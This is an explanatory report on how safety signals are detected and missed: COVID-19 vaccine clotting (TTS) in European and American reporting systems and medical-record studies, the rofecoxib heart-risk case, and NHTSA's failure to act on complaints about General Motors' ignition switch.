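By early April, EudraVigilance held 169 reports of CVST and 53 of clots in the abdominal veins among about 34 million recipients. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination* (Rzymski, Perek and Flisiak, 2021) put the total at 6.5 reports per million and suggested that this might still be within the background rate. Published estimates of the background rate range from 2 to 16 cases per million a year for CVST and from 1 to 7 for the abdominal clots.

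But those are annual rates, and the vaccine had been in use for only about three months. Even at the highest estimate, 34 million people would have about 136 cases of CVST in three months and 21 in two weeks. The 169 reports exceeded both numbers. The abdominal clots are harder to judge because, at the highest estimate, 53 cases would be possible in three months but not in two weeks.

The raw count was still poor evidence by itself. A report is not a confirmed diagnosis, some reports were probably duplicates, and the clots had been in the news for weeks by then. Rzymski and colleagues warn against comparing reporting rates directly with incidence, and note that American medical records showed 4.1 cases of CVST per million in the two weeks after an mRNA vaccine. EudraVigilance's 169 reports come to 5.0 per million, so anyone comparing only those two figures could reasonably have concluded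 that nothing was wrong.

The low platelets were much harder to explain away. British authorities had counted 79 cases of clots with low platelets by 31 March, from more than 20 million doses, according to the BMJ's *Covid-19: How AstraZeneca lost the vaccine PR war*. In EMA's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine*, an update between its two conclusions, the agency wrote that it was working with national authorities to ensure the reporting of suspected cases of unusual clots. At its April meeting it accepted a possible link. It decided that the product information should list unusual clots with low platelets as a very rare side effect, as Geddes (2021) explained in *What is the blood clotting disorder the AstraZeneca vaccine has been linked to?*

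### Six American cases

FDA had authorised the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 27 February. On 13 April, FDA and CDC recommended pausing its use after six reports of CVST with low platelets. According to Rzymski and colleagues, Americans had received 6.8 million doses by then. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) gives CDC's account of the episode.

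An observed-to-expected comparison gives an idea of how strong the evidence was. Suppose first that the investigators had ignored platelets and counted only CVST, with an assumed background of ten cases per million a year and a 14-day window:

$$6.8 \times 10 \times \frac{14}{365} \approx 2.6 \text{ expected cases}$$

Six or more would then occur by chance about 5% of the time, which is weak grounds for stopping a vaccination campaign in a pandemic. The answer also depends heavily on the background rate:

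| Assumed CVST cases per million a year | Expected in two weeks among 6.8 million people | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1 in 20 |
| 16 | 4.2 | 1 in 4 |

All three rates lie within the published range, so the same six patients could be either overwhelming evidence or nothing much.

If we count only CVST with low platelets, and assume for illustration that 1% of background CVST cases have them, the expected number of cases in the middle row drops to 0.026. The chance of six or more is then less than one in a trillion. Even if the true share were ten times as high, the chance would be only about one in three million. The real expected number was probably lower than this method gives, because many recipients had been vaccinated less than two weeks before and had not yet passed through the whole window.

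Almost any group of patients has something unusual in common, so an investigator who picks that feature after seeing them can mistake a coincidence for a real effect. European investigators had partly done this, since they chose low platelets because their first patients had them. US investigators already had the European definition when they applied it to their own reports, so the US cases were a real test of the European finding, on a different vaccine of the same type.

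The cases came from VAERS, helped by the requirement that health workers report them, and VAERS staff asked hospitals for the medical records. But without the warning from abroad, the reports probably would not have led to an alarm so soon. By 21 April, VAERS had processed 13,725 reports on the vaccine, 97% of them about non-serious events such as headache and fever. Raw reports of serious conditions were unreliable. Of 79 reports of anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, reviewers had confirmed only four and were still reviewing four more.

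V-safe, the smartphone survey, could do little to help detect TTS. Some 339,000 recipients of this vaccine had taken part by 12 April, and at the rate later found, a group that size would be expected to have about one case. Patients in intensive care were also unlikely to answer the survey's text messages.

### Which cases count

The six cases behind the pause all involved clots in the brain. During the pause, CDC and FDA identified three women with low platelets and large clots elsewhere, whom a search limited to CVST would have missed. One had clots in a neck artery and in veins of the arm and leg, another in the legs and pelvis, and the third in the abdomen and lungs. Their lowest platelet counts were 60,000, 15,000 and 20,000 per microlitre of blood. The American threshold for a low count was 150,000.

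With these three, Shay and colleagues counted 17 cases of TTS after 7.98 million doses. The count of 15 in Nair's slides probably predates the confirmation of two more brain clots in late April. The recorded number of doses also rose by more than a million during a week when hardly anyone was receiving the vaccine, presumably because clinics sent in their records late. The dose count during a fast vaccination campaign can therefore be more than a tenth too low.

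Investigators use two names for the disorder. A case counts as thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS) if the patient has a clot and a low platelet count, whatever the cause. It counts as vaccine-induced immune thrombotic thrombocytopenia (VITT) only if the patient also has PF4 antibodies and nothing else explains the case better. British specialists sorted suspected cases into definite, probable, possible and unlikely VITT using five equally weighted features: the time since vaccination, the clot, the platelet count, the PF4 antibodies, and the level of D-dimer, a fragment that dissolving clots leave in the blood.

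The stricter definition is better for deciding whether a patient has the disorder, but it makes a background rate almost impossible to calculate. Before 2021, hospitals rarely tested for PF4 antibodies in patients who had not taken heparin. Buoninfante and colleagues add that medical records had no standard code for the syndrome and often lacked platelet counts. Johnson & Johnson told the EMA workshop that without these laboratory results, a search of records would find people who happened to have both clots and low platelets, rather than cases the vaccine caused.

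### Why the rates differ so much

By June 2022, American authorities had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths after 17.0 million first doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. *Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Aid, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) gives the rate as 3.53 cases per million, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69 to 4.53. The six reports that prompted the pause amounted to 0.9 per million. The rate rose fourfold partly because some recipients had not yet had time to fall ill when the pause began, and the early definition covered only brain clots. Better recognition probably also contributed.

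Estimates for the AstraZeneca vaccine were mostly higher. Buoninfante and colleagues cite a range of 3.2 to 16.1 cases per million doses. An often-quoted British rate, 14.9 per million first doses, is near the top of that range, though the British count at the end of March 2021 had implied only about 4 per million. *Responding to COVID-19 vaccine-related safety events* (Cho, Amarasinghe and Takashima, 2023) reports regional rates as of August 2021 from 0.2 per million in Asian countries to 17.6 per million in the Nordic countries.

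Differences in diagnosis could explain much of this. A doctor needs a brain scan to find CVST, a blood count to find low platelets and a specialised test to find the antibodies. Cho and colleagues, who work for the World Health Organization's Western Pacific office, describe large gaps between richer and poorer countries in the ability to do these tests, and some Pacific islands needed specialists abroad to assess individual patients by video. Awareness alone can also cause large changes in reporting rates. In four countries of the region, reports of anaphylaxis reached as high as 128 per million doses in April 2021, but by March 2022 the highest rate in the region was below 14. Cho and colleagues suspect that nervous health workers had been overdiagnosing it.

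If poorer countries recognised only the gravest cases of TTS, the patients they reported should have died more often. The death rate in reports from low- and middle-income countries was 31.6%, against 26.5% among the 202 published patients whom Favas and colleagues reviewed, most of them from richer countries. The gap is small, and worse treatment could explain it. However, doctors in rich countries also tend to publish their gravest cases, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

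The best evidence for a biological difference comes from South Africa. Aid and colleagues report only two mild cases there after more than 9.5 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. At the American rate, there would have been about 34. They consider South African monitoring excellent. Most South Africans already had antibodies to the adenovirus in the vaccine, and these could neutralise some of the adenovirus and lower the effective dose. They also mention that no TTS deaths were identified after 90 million doses in other African countries, but this is much weaker evidence, because many of those countries would have struggled to diagnose the disorder.

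Data on second doses support the same explanation. A first dose leaves people with antibodies to the adenovirus, and American authorities found no TTS among 1.5 million people who received a second. At the first-dose rate, about five cases would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be one in 220. Another possibility is that the few susceptible people may have already developed TTS after their first dose. British doctors followed 40 patients with definite, probable or possible VITT who later had another COVID-19 vaccination, and none relapsed, but only five of them received AstraZeneca again, which is too few to rule the idea out. The South African comparison also comes from a group with a stake in the answer, because the laboratory of its senior author, Dan Barouch, helped to develop the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

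Age and sex also complicate the comparison. The early British patients were mostly women, which Buoninfante and colleagues attribute to who was vaccinated first. That explanation doesn't work for the United States, where women received half the doses but made up all 12 patients in the first detailed series of brain clots. If the risk were equal for both sexes, that would happen by chance in about one in 4,000 such series. Doctors who had read the European reports may have looked harder for clots in young women, and CVST is more common in women anyway.

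Reporting differences and biology probably both contribute, and nobody has a good estimate of how much each matters. A regulator can therefore learn little about the vaccine from a low rate in a country with few scanners, but a low rate in a country with good hospitals may help explain the cause.

### The search for the cause

Laboratory tests found no cross-reaction between PF4 and antibodies to the coronavirus spike protein. Researchers had suspected these antibodies early on because the vaccines are designed to induce them. If they also attacked PF4, every COVID-19 vaccine might carry the risk. In 11 people who caught COVID-19 after recovering from VITT, the infection didn't significantly raise PF4 antibody levels either.

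The two manufacturers proposed different explanations at the EMA workshop in 2022. AstraZeneca proposed that PF4 binds to the adenovirus shell and that the resulting complex activates immune cells that could already make PF4 antibodies. The timing of symptoms supports the idea that these cells already existed, because symptoms can begin five days after a first dose, too soon for an entirely new antibody response. Johnson & Johnson found no strong binding between PF4 and its vaccine, and suggested that a chemical artefact had affected the experiments that did. It proposed instead that a combination of the spike protein, inflammation and the patient's predisposition caused the disorder.

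Antibodies from five VITT patients all used the same variant of one antibody gene, which is consistent with some kind of predisposition. But roughly one person in twenty has PF4 antibodies, most of them harmless, so testing for them before vaccination would not have identified the people at risk.

Later research has extended beyond vaccines. Doctors had already seen dangerous PF4 antibodies after viral infections and knee operations. Titus, writing for pathologists in 2025, reported that researchers were still choosing names for a group of related disorders, including one in which the patient's body keeps making a single harmful antibody. Evidence for VITT after other types of vaccine remains weak. Aid and colleagues mention three cases of TTS after Moderna's vaccine. Haematologists who searched the literature up to October 2025 found 42 possible cases after vaccines without an adenovirus,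 but only five met the criteria for definite VITT, and none of those was wholly convincing.

### Restrictions and the dispute over the pause

On 23 April 2021, the committee that advises CDC on vaccines reaffirmed its recommendation of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for all adults, and FDA added a warning about clots, chiefly in women aged 18 to 49. Britain had already advised on 7 April that people under 30 should have a vaccine other than AstraZeneca's where possible, and it later raised that age to 40. Denmark stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine in April. Norway did the same in May on the advice of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, which said it had weighed studies of medical records among other evidence.

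The Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell out of use more slowly. CDC said in December 2021 that it preferred the mRNA vaccines, and in May 2022 FDA restricted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another. FDA revoked the authorisation in 2023 at the company's request. AstraZeneca withdrew its own vaccine from the EU market in 2024, citing a surplus of newer products. The risk of TTS had changed little since 2021, but other vaccines had become plentiful, so there was less benefit in keeping these two.

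More than 20 European countries paused use of AstraZeneca's vaccine in March 2021, a decision that was contested from the start. According to Science's *It's a very special picture* (2021), vaccine safety experts found the cases alarming, while public health officials worried about the effects of the interruption. The vaccine cost only a couple of dollars a dose and kept in an ordinary refrigerator, so doubts about it could do harm far beyond Europe. *Can AstraZeneca dispel doubts about its shots?* (Marsa, 2021) reported experts' fears that the world would turn away from it.

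In April 2021, COVID-19 was killing about 5,000 Americans a week, or one adult in 50,000. Suppose the US pause delayed the vaccination of a million people by ten days, none of them switched to another vaccine, and the injection would have protected them fully from the first day. The delay would have led to about 29 deaths from COVID-19, while a million doses cause about half a death from TTS. These assumptions overstate the deaths from the delay, since many Americans could get an mRNA vaccine within days. In a country with no alternative vaccine, a pause would have been much harder to justify.

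Fewer TTS cases during those ten days would therefore not have been a sufficient reason to pause the vaccine. The better argument for the pause is that doctors needed to know about the disorder before they treated it. Half of the first 12 American patients with brain clots received heparin, and the announcement of the pause warned against its use. People already vaccinated also learned which symptoms to take seriously. FDA could have sent the same warning without pausing the vaccine, but busy doctors might have paid less attention to it.

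The pause's effect on public confidence is harder to establish. Daily vaccinations in the United States peaked in mid-April 2021 and then fell, which fits the claim that the pause frightened people. But most of the people keenest on vaccination had already had a dose by then, so a decline was likely anyway. Supporters of the pause argue that being open about six cases in almost seven million doses made the system more trustworthy, and that concealing them would have done more damage once they became known. Because the pause was national, there is no comparable group of Americans who never heard of it, so the decline alone doesn't show how the pause affected confidence.

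Cho and colleagues argued that countries without cases shouldn't automatically suspend a vaccine because another country had. Their office drew up a decision chart for governments to weigh the vaccine's benefit against a possible link, with the option to continue vaccinating with extra precautions. They say the chart helped countries avoid unnecessary suspensions, but they don't compare those countries with ones that didn't use it.

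## What medical-record studies add to voluntary reports

A voluntary report exists only if somebody connected an illness with a product. In *active surveillance*, analysts can find harms without anyone having made that connection, by regularly searching the medical records of a known population and comparing how often illness occurs in people who use the product and in similar people who don't. Because the records show both who fell ill and who used the product, the analysts can calculate a true rate.

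### The Vaccine Safety Datalink

The CDC set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990 with several large American health-care organisations. These organisations insure and treat their members, so their records show which vaccines each member had and who later went to hospital, much as an AI developer's usage logs cover all of its users. *Incidence of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the Vaccine Safety Datalink* (Hanson, Goddard and colleagues, 2022) reports a population of 10.2 million people aged 12 and over, roughly 3% of Americans.

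For the COVID-19 vaccines, analysts monitored 23 serious outcomes, including heart attack, stroke and inflammation of the heart muscle, and received new data every week. According to *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (2021), unvaccinated people may differ from vaccinated people in ways that medical records don't capture, so the analysts compared people who were 1 to 21 days past a dose with people who were 22 to 42 days past theirs. They made each comparison on the same calendar day, so a wave of infections would affect both groups alike. They also adjusted for age, sex, race and ethnicity, and health plan. The method suits harms that appear within three weeks, because a longer-lasting effect would raise the rate in both groups.

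The analysts tested every week, so they counted an outcome as a signal only if its one-sided p-value was below 0.0048. This kept the chance of a false alarm over two years under 5%.

For selected outcomes, reviewers then read the patients' notes, because a diagnosis code can be wrong or out of date. Among people who had the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 22 had a new code for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system damages the nerves, and reviewers confirmed only 11. Across all the vaccines, they rejected 53 cases. In 19 of those, the patient had a history of the syndrome but no new symptoms, and in 13, doctors had ruled the syndrome out.

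By 26 June 2021 the Datalink had covered 11.8 million doses of the mRNA vaccines without a signal. For the most common kind of stroke, the adjusted rate ratio was 0.97 (95% interval 0.87 to 1.08), so an increase of more than about 8% was unlikely. Voluntary reports can't provide that kind of reassurance. But the tests also produced no signal for inflammation of the heart muscle, which the mRNA vaccines do occasionally cause, mostly in young men. Pooling all ages probably diluted the effect. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly tests that did produce signals for it after mRNA vaccines. The Korean researchers had records on more than 43 million people and split them by age.

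FDA's counterpart for drugs, Sentinel, grew out of the same 2007 law that requires FDA to screen its drug reports every two weeks. Insurers and health systems keep their own records and run FDA's analyses on them. FDA also monitors vaccines under the Sentinel initiative. According to *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, its analysts followed 21 listed outcomes in children through three databases of insurance claims. They could test only 15, because they had no historical rates for the other six. Claims also arrive late. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review of such systems, includes an American study that adjusted its historical rates for the delay.

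AEMS, the public database that FDA launched in 2026, does not replace either system because it combines voluntary reports without adding a comparison group. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of CDC's vaccine advisory committee, which had regularly heard Datalink results.

### Nine cases and no alarm

Guillain-Barré syndrome exposed a weakness in the weekly tests. After 483,053 doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, nine confirmed cases began in the first three weeks and one in the next three. If the risk were the same in both periods, the chance that at least nine of the ten would fall in the first is

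$$\frac{10+1}{2^{10}} = \frac{11}{1{,}024} \approx 0.011$$

That is above 0.0048, so even nine cases against one would not have triggered an alarm in this simplified version of the test. The real test had even less information because almost two-thirds of the doses were given within seven weeks, so on most days few people were in the later period to compare with those in the earlier one.

The historical background rate of two cases per 100,000 people a year leads to a very different result. At that rate, the analysts would have expected 0.56 cases in the first three weeks, and the probability of nine or more would be about 1 in 120 million.

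FDA had already added a warning to the vaccine's fact sheet in July 2021, because voluntary reports to VAERS showed a higher rate of Guillain-Barré for Johnson & Johnson than for the mRNA vaccines. Abara, Gee and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Reports of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the United States*, that the reporting rate was nine to twelve times as high, based on 488 million doses of all three vaccines. Hanson and colleagues added diagnoses that reviewers had checked and a rate of 18.6 cases per million doses in the first three weeks after vaccination. The Datalink was more useful here for confirming the harm than for discovering it.

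### Clots after the adenovirus vaccines

In 2021 Pottegård and colleagues published a study of 281,264 people in Denmark and Norway who had received a first dose of AstraZeneca's vaccine. They counted diagnoses in national health registers and compared the totals with those expected from general population rates. They found 59 clots in the veins, compared with an expected 30. The BMJ's *Thrombosis and bleeding after the Oxford-AstraZeneca covid-19 vaccination* (2021) gives the excess as 11 per 100,000 vaccinations (95% interval 5.6 to 17), with no increase in heart attacks or strokes. Clots in the brain's veins were about 20 times as frequent as expected (interval 8 to 42), an excess of 2.5 per 100,000, according to *Arterial events, venous thromboembolism, thrombocytopenia, and bleeding after vaccination with Oxford-AstraZeneca ChAdOx1-S*, a summary by the NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service.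 Those figures correspond to seven cases, compared with an expected third of a case or so.

EMA's count that March, which had shown no overall rise in clots, was 23 reports per million vaccinated people. The Nordic registers recorded about 210 per million for clots in veins alone. The populations and follow-up periods differed, but a ninefold gap suggests that most clots in vaccinated people were never reported to EMA. Its total could easily have looked normal even if the vaccine had doubled the rate of clots.

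Whether the vaccine did double it is less certain. An excess of 110 clots per million is far above any estimate for TTS, and the Norwegian Institute of Public Health noted that the study had not examined VITT directly. Publicity may have led to more diagnoses of clots among vaccinated people. *Association of COVID-19 vaccines ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2*, a study of 46 million adults in England, warns that estimates from case reports can be biased if doctors diagnose vaccinated people more readily, and registers can be biased in the same way. The English researchers found lower rates of major clots after vaccination than in unvaccinated people, probably more because of who came forward for vaccination than because of any protection from the vaccine.

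Researchers can get around such differences with a self-controlled study, which compares how often an illness occurs just after the injection with how often it occurs at other times in the same person's life. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* applied this design to 29 million vaccinated people in England and found about a 30% higher risk of low platelets after AstraZeneca's vaccine. Another British self-controlled study found that the vaccine roughly doubled the rate of brain clots (ratio 1.93, interval 1.20 to 3.11). The Nordic ratio was ten times as high. Age may explain much of the gap, because half of the Nordic recipients were under about 45, while Britain had vaccinated many older people, in whom EMA found no excess.

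*Comparative risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome or thromboembolic events* (Li, Burn and colleagues, 2022) compared the vaccines with one another, which is more useful to someone who already intends to have one. The researchers used databases in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, the UK and the US, and followed people for 28 days after a dose. They estimated each person's probability of receiving one vaccine rather than the other from their age, illnesses and medicines, then matched recipients with similar probabilities. They also tracked 92 outcomes that no vaccine should cause. If those appeared to rise after one vaccine, the comparison was biased, and the researchers corrected their other estimates accordingly.

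| Comparison after a first dose | Outcome | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca with Pfizer | Low platelets | 1.33 | 1.18 to 1.50 |
| AstraZeneca with Pfizer, UK only | Any clot with low platelets | 1.29 | 0.94 to 1.77 |
| Johnson & Johnson with Pfizer | Low platelets | 1.08 | 0.58 to 1.99 |
| Johnson & Johnson with Pfizer | Clot in a vein with low platelets | 2.26 | 0.93 to 5.52 |

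Only the first row shows a clear increase, of about eight extra cases of low platelets per 100,000 people. Both intervals for clots with low platelets (TTS) include 1, so the study could not establish that either vaccine carried a higher risk of TTS than Pfizer's. Regulators had accepted the link more than a year before the study appeared. An analysis of VAERS that Li and colleagues cite found 3.83 cases per million doses of Johnson & Johnson and 0.00855 per million doses of the mRNA vaccines, a ratio of about 450. Publicity may have inflated that ratio, but it is unlikely to have raised it from 2 to 450.

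### Why millions of people were too few

The American data in the clot comparison included about 639,000 recipients of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. The researchers had taken a 20% sample of the database because analysing all of it would have taken too much computing. VAERS found roughly three to four cases of TTS per million doses, a rate that would produce about two cases among 639,000 people. Even a full million would have three or four, and a count of four is compatible with a true average anywhere from 1 to 10. In Scotland, researchers had records on 2.53 million vaccinated people and found six with brain clots after vaccination. *First-dose ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccines and thrombocytopenic, thromboembolic and hemorrhagic events* calls such numbers too small for reliable conclusions. VAERS misses many cases, but it covers every dose in the country, and by mid-2022 American authorities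 had confirmed 60 cases of TTS after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

The codes caused a second problem, which a larger population would not have solved. A person counted as having TTS if the records showed a clot and, within ten days before or after it, a diagnosis of low platelets or a count below 150,000. Someone who had a stroke during cancer treatment could qualify. By this definition, the American data contained 11 cases with clots in the veins after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, when about two were expected. But they also contained 13 such cases among 2.4 million recipients of Pfizer's vaccine, when the VAERS rate implied practically none. So most of the 13, and probably many of the 11, were not TTS.

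In Britain the coded rate works out at about 64 per million over 28 days after AstraZeneca's vaccine and 51 per million after Pfizer's. Suppose that the 51 are all coincidences and that AstraZeneca's vaccine adds 15 true cases per million, close to the usual British estimate. The rate ratio would then be

$$\frac{51+15}{51} \approx 1.29$$

This equals the estimate in the table, but the interval is so wide that the exact match is luck. A vaccine could increase true TTS several hundredfold and still produce a ratio of 1.3, because coincidental cases far outnumber the real ones. Reviewers could remove many of the coincidental cases by reading the notes, as they did for Guillain-Barré, but that is much harder in a network of anonymised databases whose owners share only summary results.

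### Rofecoxib and the common harm

FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Its main attraction was that it damaged the stomach less than older painkillers, but it also raised the risk of heart attacks. This harm was far more frequent than TTS, yet much harder to notice. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one would rarely have suspected the drug.

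The first strong evidence came from the VIGOR trial, published in November 2000. Researchers gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. The full data contained 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and four on naproxen, though the published paper left out three of the 20. Merck argued that naproxen had protected people from heart attacks. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

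A later trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with placebo in 2,586 people to test whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. Heart attacks, strokes and other clot-related events affected 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years. The ratio of these rates was 1.92, with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

Medical-record studies also found a higher heart risk with rofecoxib. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues examined 8,143 cases of serious heart disease among 1.4 million painkiller users in California. All were members of Kaiser Permanente, whose regional branches also supply much of the Datalink's data. The risk on rofecoxib was 1.59 times that on celecoxib, a similar drug (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.32). Graham presented the results in August 2004, a month before rofecoxib's withdrawal.

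In APPROVe, rofecoxib caused about 7,200 extra events per million patient-years, roughly 2,000 times the number of TTS cases per million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Doctors had plenty of cases to report, but nobody knew what share they were reporting, and that uncertainty was larger than the drug's effect. At the trial's rates, a million patient-years would include 7,800 events without the drug and 15,000 with it. If doctors reported 10% of the events without the drug and 5% of those with it, there would be 780 and 750 reports, and the totals would give no sign that the drug nearly doubles the risk.

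TTS is so rare without vaccination that no plausible change in reporting could have produced the same pattern. To detect a moderate rise in a common illness, investigators need a comparison group in which they find cases the same way they do among people who take the drug. A trial of a few thousand people can detect a harm as frequent as rofecoxib's.

### Illnesses that nobody listed

A comparison group helps only if the analysts are looking for the illness. The Datalink's weekly monitoring began in December 2020, three months before doctors described TTS, so TTS must have been added to the list of outcomes after monitoring began. It was on the list by June 2021. The Korean researchers tested for three possible harms in their 43 million people and would have missed any others.

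Analysts can partly get around this with scan statistics, which search thousands of diagnosis codes at once for any that cluster after an injection. The method can still find only conditions that have a code. In early 2021 it might have detected brain clots and low platelets separately, but not the combination, which had no code of its own.

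## Vehicle complaints and the General Motors ignition switch

Engineers can take a suspect part out of a car and test it, but doctors can rarely test whether a drug harmed a particular patient. Vehicle investigators need fewer reports than drug regulators because the reports only have to lead them to the right part. For more than ten years, NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, held reports that pointed to the ignition switch in several small General Motors (GM) cars, but it never opened an investigation of the switch.

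After GM recalled the cars in 2014, the Secretary of Transportation asked the inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT), who audits its agencies, to examine how NHTSA had handled the reports. The DOT Office of Inspector General's report, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), criticizes almost every step.

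### From a complaint to an investigation

Vehicle owners sent NHTSA nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014. One employee did the first review of every complaint, about 330 each working day, and other duties took up roughly half his time. If that left him four hours a day, he had about 44 seconds per complaint. He forwarded about 10% to eight specialists and set the rest aside. The specialists were supposed to search all the complaints for similar cases, but four of the eight told the auditors they didn't do so consistently, sometimes because it took too long.

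If each complaint has a 10% chance of being forwarded, the specialists will on average see two of the 20 complaints about a defect, and there is a 12% chance they will see none. In practice, the chance depended on what the complaint was about. The first reader was supposed to forward most complaints about airbags that failed to deploy, but he gave low priority to engine trouble.

Many owners also blamed the wrong part. NHTSA's online form asked them to choose up to three parts from a list of 18, without defining any of them. The first reader estimated that 50 to 75% of complaints named the wrong part and that about 25% gave too little detail to judge the danger. These are one man's estimates, but nobody else had read as many complaints. The form did not accept photographs or police reports, although the US regulator of household products let people attach up to 25 files.

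A specialist who saw a pattern could propose an investigation to senior staff, but staff disagreed about how much evidence a proposal needed. NHTSA's lawyers said the agency could force a recall if it showed that a problem was severe and either frequent or traceable to a particular cause. The head of the screening division wanted evidence of severity, frequency and a particular cause before an investigation began. One screener put a brake part in a freezer to see how ice affected it, though such testing was a job for investigators, who had better access to test facilities and manufacturers' data.

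About 70% of the investigations from 2011 and 2012 ended in a recall. A rate this high can come from good judgement or from turning down anything doubtful. The office seldom reconsidered rejected proposals, so it had little chance to find out which explanation was right. One investigative chief feared that opening too many fruitless investigations would damage the office's credibility with manufacturers. Screeners learned to anticipate rejection. One did not propose investigating hoods that flew open during driving, because earlier proposals about hood latches had failed.

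A 2011 audit had already criticised the office's record-keeping, according to *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects* (Scovel, 2014), the inspector general's testimony to a Senate subcommittee. NHTSA's database did not show whether staff reviewed complaints on time or used them in an investigation, and the panel that decided on proposals did not fully record its reasons. NHTSA responded with a standard form and two codes for rejected proposals, "minimal hazard indicated" and "no actionable trend indicated". The auditors accepted this and closed their recommendation in December 2012. During the following year, NHTSA rejected 32 of 56 proposals about cars and light trucks and documented no justification for 18 of them.

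### What manufacturers send

Manufacturers' quarterly early warning reports should have made up for some of these weaknesses. The companies sort incidents under 24 codes, such as steering, seats and airbags. A vehicle may have more than 15,000 components, so each code covers over 600 on average. NHTSA staff said that if an airbag component located inside a seat was faulty, a manufacturer could report it under airbags, seats or the electrical system. If a manufacturer asked which code to use, the staff let it decide.

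Staff told the auditors that some manufacturers exploited this freedom by writing phrases such as "strange odor" instead of "fire" in their reports, so that incidents would not count as fire-related.

Inconsistent coding can hide a defect even when everyone codes reports honestly. Suppose a vehicle model normally has 100 reports a quarter under each of 24 codes, and a new defect adds 40 reports in total. If all 40 arrive under one code, its count rises to 140, and a count that high would occur by chance about once in 10,000 quarters. If they are spread evenly over four codes, each count rises to 110. A given code reaches 110 by chance about one quarter in six, so about four of the 24 codes would do so in a normal quarter.

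NHTSA ran four statistical tests on the counts, but it had not consistently worked out what the results would look like if there were no defect. Staff therefore could not tell an unusual count from ordinary variation. One test gave different results when repeated on the same data. Its developer said that should not happen, but NHTSA's managers did not consider it a problem. The staff who interpreted the results told the auditors they had no training in statistics.

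The most useful early warning documents were field reports from outside the dealerships, such as a company employee's description of a failure. Some manufacturers included an analysis of the cause, and others sent a few lines. NHTSA ran a fifth program to select reports for staff to read, but the program could not read every file format.

NHTSA also had little idea what was missing from manufacturers' reports. The director of its defects office said it relied on the "honor system", and the agency had never used its power to check manufacturers' records for compliance with the reporting rules. One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA employees called the company about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omission in October 2014. A maker of recreational vehicles failed to report its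 early warning data for ten years, even though NHTSA noticed in the first year.

### The ignition switch

An ignition switch has a "run" position for driving and an "accessory" position that keeps the radio on while the engine is off. GM's specification required a twist of at least 10 newton-centimetres to move the key out of "run", about the torque exerted by a one-kilogram weight hung a centimetre off centre. The defective switches turned more easily, so a heavy key ring, a bump in the road or the driver's knee could move the key to "accessory". The engine then stopped, the driver lost power assistance for steering and braking, and the airbags had no power to deploy in a crash.

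Between January 2003 and the first recall in February 2014, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the affected models. GM sent about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on them from 2003 to 2013. These totals include every kind of trouble with the cars, so only some of the reports concerned the switch. But several described it exactly, as the auditors found when they went back through the files:

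| When | What the document described | Where it was filed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A Saturn Ion's engine stopped three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | "Unknown or other" and headlight switch |
| March 2005 | A GM employee's Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a highway when a knee hit the key holder | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | A GM bulletin told dealers that keys could turn by accident and cut electrical systems | Steering |
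| May 2007 | A GM employee's Pontiac Solstice shut off several times when a knee hit the key ring | Electrical |
| June 2007 | A police report on a fatal Cobalt crash suggested that the switch had disabled the airbags | No listed component |

NHTSA's contractors chose the codes for the 2003 complaint, and GM chose the others.

The Wisconsin state trooper who wrote the police report made the connection that NHTSA missed between the ignition turning off and the airbags not deploying. He noted that the key of the wrecked Cobalt appeared to be in the accessory position, which would have kept the airbags from deploying. He then searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about 2005 Cobalts whose ignition had turned off during driving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or key chain.

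Two NHTSA employees read the trooper's report in 2007, and neither recorded his explanation. One of them, an airbag investigator, noticed that the car's data recorder showed the ignition in the accessory position, but he concluded that the airbags had failed because of the long delay between the first and last impacts. NHTSA's crash investigators had also examined the wreck and listed the switch as a possible cause. They said they sent their report to the defects office in April 2007, but the office told the auditors that its staff did not review it.

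In September 2007 a screener proposed an investigation of airbags that failed to deploy in Cobalts and Ions. His proposal listed 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. The panel rejected it in November without recording why. Staff later explained that the panel had blamed unbelted drivers and cars that left the road. The airbag investigator had also argued that the two models had a similar complaint rate to comparable cars.

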